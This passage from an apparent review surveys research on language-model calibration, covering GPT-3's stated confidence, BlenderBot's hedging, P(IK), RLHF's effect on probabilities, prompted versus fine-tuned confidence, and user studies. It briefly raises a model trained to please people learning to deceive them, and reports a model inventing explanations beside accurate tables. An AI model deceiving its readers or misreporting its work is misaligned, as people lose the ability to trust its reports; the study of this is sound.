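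A model's accuracy record may be equally useful for training another model to predict when the first will be right. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports on a model that answers questions about images. Training it on its own accuracy record made its predictions of its accuracy follow its particular weaknesses more closely than training it on other models' records. But a different model, trained to read the first model's answers, did about as well.

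### What this means for GPT-3's arithmetic

Lin and colleagues did not test whether another language model could have predicted GPT-3's arithmetic mistakes. Their regression on surface cues was a poor substitute because it could not account for multiplication being harder than addition, whereas another language model probably could. A model trained on the same questions, answers and confidence labels might have matched GPT-3's calibration.

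GPT-3's stated confidence may therefore have reflected which arithmetic is hard for language models in general. This is more plausible because Ashuach and colleagues found self-knowledge about facts but none about mathematics. GPT-3's training also encouraged it, because the labels set the same target for every question in a sub-task.

However, the later tests used different models and methods. Ashuach and colleagues studied newer models that worked through word problems and competition mathematics step by step, and their probes read the hidden states before the model answered. GPT-3 answered short arithmetic questions without showing any working and stated its confidence after answering. Its success may have depended partly on which sums and products it had memorized, which would make the task more like recalling facts. If so, GPT-3 could have had some self-knowledge that the later mathematics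 tests would not reveal.

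## What the experiments share, where they differ and what they did not test

Lin and colleagues, Mielke and colleagues, and Kadavath and colleagues each found a way to show when a model was likely to be wrong, but in different forms. The table compares the three designs. GPT-3's accuracies are the averages reconstructed earlier from its constant baseline.

| | BlenderBot | GPT-3 | Anthropic's P(IK) |
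|---|---|---|---|
| What the method reports | A confident or hedged wording | A percentage, or a name standing for a range | A number that a user would not see |
| What produces it | A calibrator picks the tone and a modified BlenderBot writes the sentence | GPT-3, in its own text | A value head added to the model |
| Training label | Whether BlenderBot's answer contained an accepted answer | GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task | 30 graded attempts at each question |
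| When | After a draft answer | After the answer | Before any answer |
| Model's accuracy | 4.8% | 26% in training, 58% and 18% on the two test sets | Varied by task, and low on GSM8K |
| Test on new kinds of question | None | From addition and subtraction to other arithmetic | From trivia to arithmetic, stories, code and school math |

Apart from some early P(IK) trials that Anthropic's team abandoned, only GPT-3 wrote out a probability itself. BlenderBot's replies expressed doubt in words, but a separate network determined when they should. P(IK) was also a probability, but in the later trials no model wrote it out.

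Later papers sometimes blur this difference. Lin and colleagues got their main results by fine-tuning, and Kadavath and colleagues read their probabilities from the model's numerical outputs, not from its text, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes both papers as showing that models can express calibrated confidence "when prompted appropriately".

All three groups got their training labels by grading the model's own answers, and they used only answers that a program could check. Most were short, such as a name or an integer, though Anthropic's team also used Python functions and worked math solutions.

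GPT-3's stated confidence and P(IK) were both better calibrated on the kinds of questions used in training than on new kinds. Mielke and colleagues tested BlenderBot's hedging only on further questions from TriviaQA, so their results don't show whether it was also less well calibrated on new kinds.

The experiments needed questions with known answers, so they could not test calibration on statements that nobody can check yet. Lin and colleagues wanted calibrated models partly for such statements, including economic forecasts and proposed solutions to open problems in mathematics. They also listed chat, long answers and subjects such as history and biology as untested.

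### Chat models trained on human preferences

Most people use language models that companies have trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's responses, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. None of the three groups trained such a model to report its confidence. BlenderBot was a chatbot, but it had learned from example conversations rather than through RLHF.

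RLHF could easily spoil a model's calibration. Suppose a model gives option A a 70% chance of being right, and people reward right answers. Choosing A every time gets the most reward, so training pushes the model's probability of choosing A towards 100%, although the chance that A is right is still 70%.

Kadavath and colleagues saw something like this in a quick test of their own RLHF models. The probabilities these models gave to answer options were very poorly calibrated. The researchers then adjusted the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme. With two options, a temperature of *T* changes a probability *p* to

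$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Using a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration on three different evaluations. This temperature lowers a probability of 99% to 86% and one of 90% to 71%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

With two options, adjusting the temperature never changes how answers rank by probability. Its success therefore suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the models' certainty without destroying their information about which answers were likely to be right. One temperature worked for all three evaluations, which is useful because a developer would otherwise need graded answers from every new task.

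Adjusting the temperature improves calibration only when someone can read and adjust the model's probabilities, so it doesn't help a person reading a chatbot's reply. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix, and that some of their other methods might not work as well on RLHF models. They did not address the possibility that a model trained to please people could learn to deceive them, which would undermine any self-report.

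### Whether asking is enough

A chat model that already has usable information about its errors might state its confidence well when simply asked. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on five chat models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They compared the confidence a model stated with how often it gave its most common answer in ten attempts. They also asked for four guesses, each with a probability, and used the most probable one.

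| Calibration error | TriviaQA | SciQ (school science) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, agreement among ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, stated with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT, stated with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
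| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in every case, and having the model consider alternatives helped a great deal on the two harder sets. Similarly, Anthropic found that a model was better at judging an answer after seeing its other attempts.

Tian and colleagues also had the models choose from everyday phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely". They converted each phrase to the probability that 123 survey respondents had attached to it. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, both models had lower calibration errors with these phrases than with a single stated number. The GPT-3 experiment could not have shown this, because its reported results for words used arbitrary names instead of such phrases.

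Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported much less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They tested five models, including GPT-4, on reasoning and professional questions. On school math problems, the models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but their accuracy at each level was much lower. Better prompts could reduce the calibration error considerably, but the models still had trouble giving their wrong answers less confidence than their right ones. In one comparison, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Methods that used the model's internal probabilities were not much better, at 0.605.

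The two sets of results are compatible. A model that gives 90% confidence on nearly every question will look well calibrated on questions it gets right 90% of the time and badly overconfident on hard ones. Tian and colleagues' figures fit this, since the errors for a single guess were lowest on TriviaQA and highest on TruthfulQA. Their comparison was also fairly easy on stated confidence, because RLHF may already have made the sampled probabilities less reliable.

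Kapoor and colleagues examined the dispute using open-weight models, which they could both prompt and fine-tune. They changed MMLU to require free-form answers, to resemble what a chatbot has to do. When prompted for their confidence, more accurate models were no better calibrated, and their AUROC was only slightly higher. The best prompted model did far worse than the worst fine-tuned one, LLaMA-2 7B.

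Fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the methods that needed no training. More examples kept helping, but with diminishing returns after about 5,000. Both figures are well below the 50,000 answers used to train BlenderBot's calibrator.

The training also had to keep the model close to its original predictions. When Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from them, average calibration error fell from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. Without the penalty, the model separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well, but its probabilities were much further from how often it was right.

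These results make a good case for training on graded examples, at least for small open-weight models, but they don't show that a chat model can learn to *write* a reliable probability. Kapoor and colleagues' best method used the probability of a "yes" token, much like the indirect logit in the GPT-3 experiment, and it needed separate weights for answering and judging. Tian and colleagues got their most consistent results from large commercial models. Asking for confidence worked less reliably with Llama 2 70B, the only open-weight model they tested.

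### Stated confidence in current models

Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice their own mistakes. ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions had answers the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The rest involved precise calculation, physical scenarios, or recall of a specific word from a well-known book.

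One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question. The table compares the volunteer with three of the models. Its fourth column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the Brier score each would have got by always stating their own average accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant at own accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
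| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The two best models had slightly lower (better) Brier scores than the volunteer, but they also answered more questions correctly, which lowers the score by itself. Compared with giving every answer the same confidence, the volunteer's stated confidence cut the score by about half, Claude's by 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 28%. By that measure, the volunteer judged their own answers best, although one person is a very small sample.

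GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at the high one, at 0.121. Newer models did not always do better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than Google's older models.

The same two leading models had very different results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 extremely hard academic questions. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for the test, calculates calibration error from each model's stated confidence. Its February 2026 figures, as reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, show a calibration error of 46% and an accuracy of 34% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a calibration error of 50% and an accuracy of 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

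Scale AI uses a root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps extra weight, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 0.069 and 0.086 above. But because no gap can exceed 1, the average gap must be at least the square of the root-mean-square error. The average gap is therefore at least 21 points for Claude and 25 for Gemini, about three times as large as on ConfidenceBench. Errors in the test's answer key may account for some of this gap. One investigation suggested that around 30% of the test's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

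A more likely explanation is that ConfidenceBench makes difficulty easy to recognize. Anyone asked the colour of a kiosk they have never seen can only guess, and the prompt explains that 25% means a random guess. The difficulty of a hard chemistry question is less obvious.

A model that is always confident can also look well calibrated on an easy test. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several newer models 34 questions on reading charts, each in three versions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time, so its calibration looks almost perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated nearly the same average confidence, 97.8%, but was right only 84.3% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but stated an average confidence of only 89.3%.

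In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a more powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on the kind of question Lin and colleagues had in mind. In August 2026 they asked it for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave its probability of settling each one, then tried to solve it. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

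The model solved nine of the 87 problems, or 10.3%, with computer-checked proofs. Its average stated probability had been 61.7%. Its Brier score was 0.351, while always stating 10.3% would have scored about 0.09.

| Stated probability | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The request made good calibration difficult. By choosing the problems that looked most promising, the model also chose those whose chances it had overestimated, and every probability on the list had to be at least 50%. A well-calibrated model would have had to reply that it could not find 100 such problems. The experiment therefore shows overconfidence about problems the model chose, and the model might have been less overconfident about problems chosen by someone else.

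Its probabilities were still useful for deciding which problems to try first. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but that figure is quite uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely linked problems. P(IK) was also better at ranking unfamiliar arithmetic questions than at estimating the chance of success, though its estimates were mostly too low rather than too high.

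*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models on judging whether a text was faithful to its source. The verdicts of the newest GPT, Claude and Gemini models fitted their stated confidence better than the previous generation's did. Consistency therefore seems to be improving, though a consistent model can still be wrong.

### Long answers and the people who read them

All three early experiments treated an answer as either right or wrong, which makes less sense as answers get longer. If a report contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Giving only that figure would make the report seem doubtful, though nearly everything in it is probably correct, and the reader would not know which claims to check.

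This problem had already come up when BlenderBot's graders accepted replies that added something false to the right answer. Sánchez describes a more serious case from practical use, in which Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with invented explanations. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens. Sánchez's remedy is to link every statement to the document that supports it, so readers can check the evidence without relying on the model's confidence.

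Attaching confidence to each claim can work too, as it did in Band and colleagues' hedged paragraphs, at least for trivia.

None of the 2022 experiments measured whether the reported confidence helped anyone. The people who rated BlenderBot's tone often disagreed, so readers may interpret the same hedge differently.

Kapoor and colleagues tested how confidence scores affect people by having 181 participants take a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B. Participants saw the model's answer to each question and a confidence score. The scores came from a fine-tuned estimator for some participants and from prompting the model for others, and the rest saw random numbers.

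With the fine-tuned scores, people agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high than when it was low. They did not do this with the random numbers, so they were not simply trusting any large percentage. The scores improved the weakest participants' results more than average accuracy. This may be because a low score gives people a reason to distrust an answer but does not show them the right one.

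Kapoor and colleagues call their study preliminary, and their published comparison covers only about 20 people for each kind of score. In an even smaller study by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, the trained model misled people less often, which is consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' result.

In both studies, the helpful confidence estimates came from training on graded answers. The prompted scores in Kapoor and colleagues' study were so close together that they gave participants little information.
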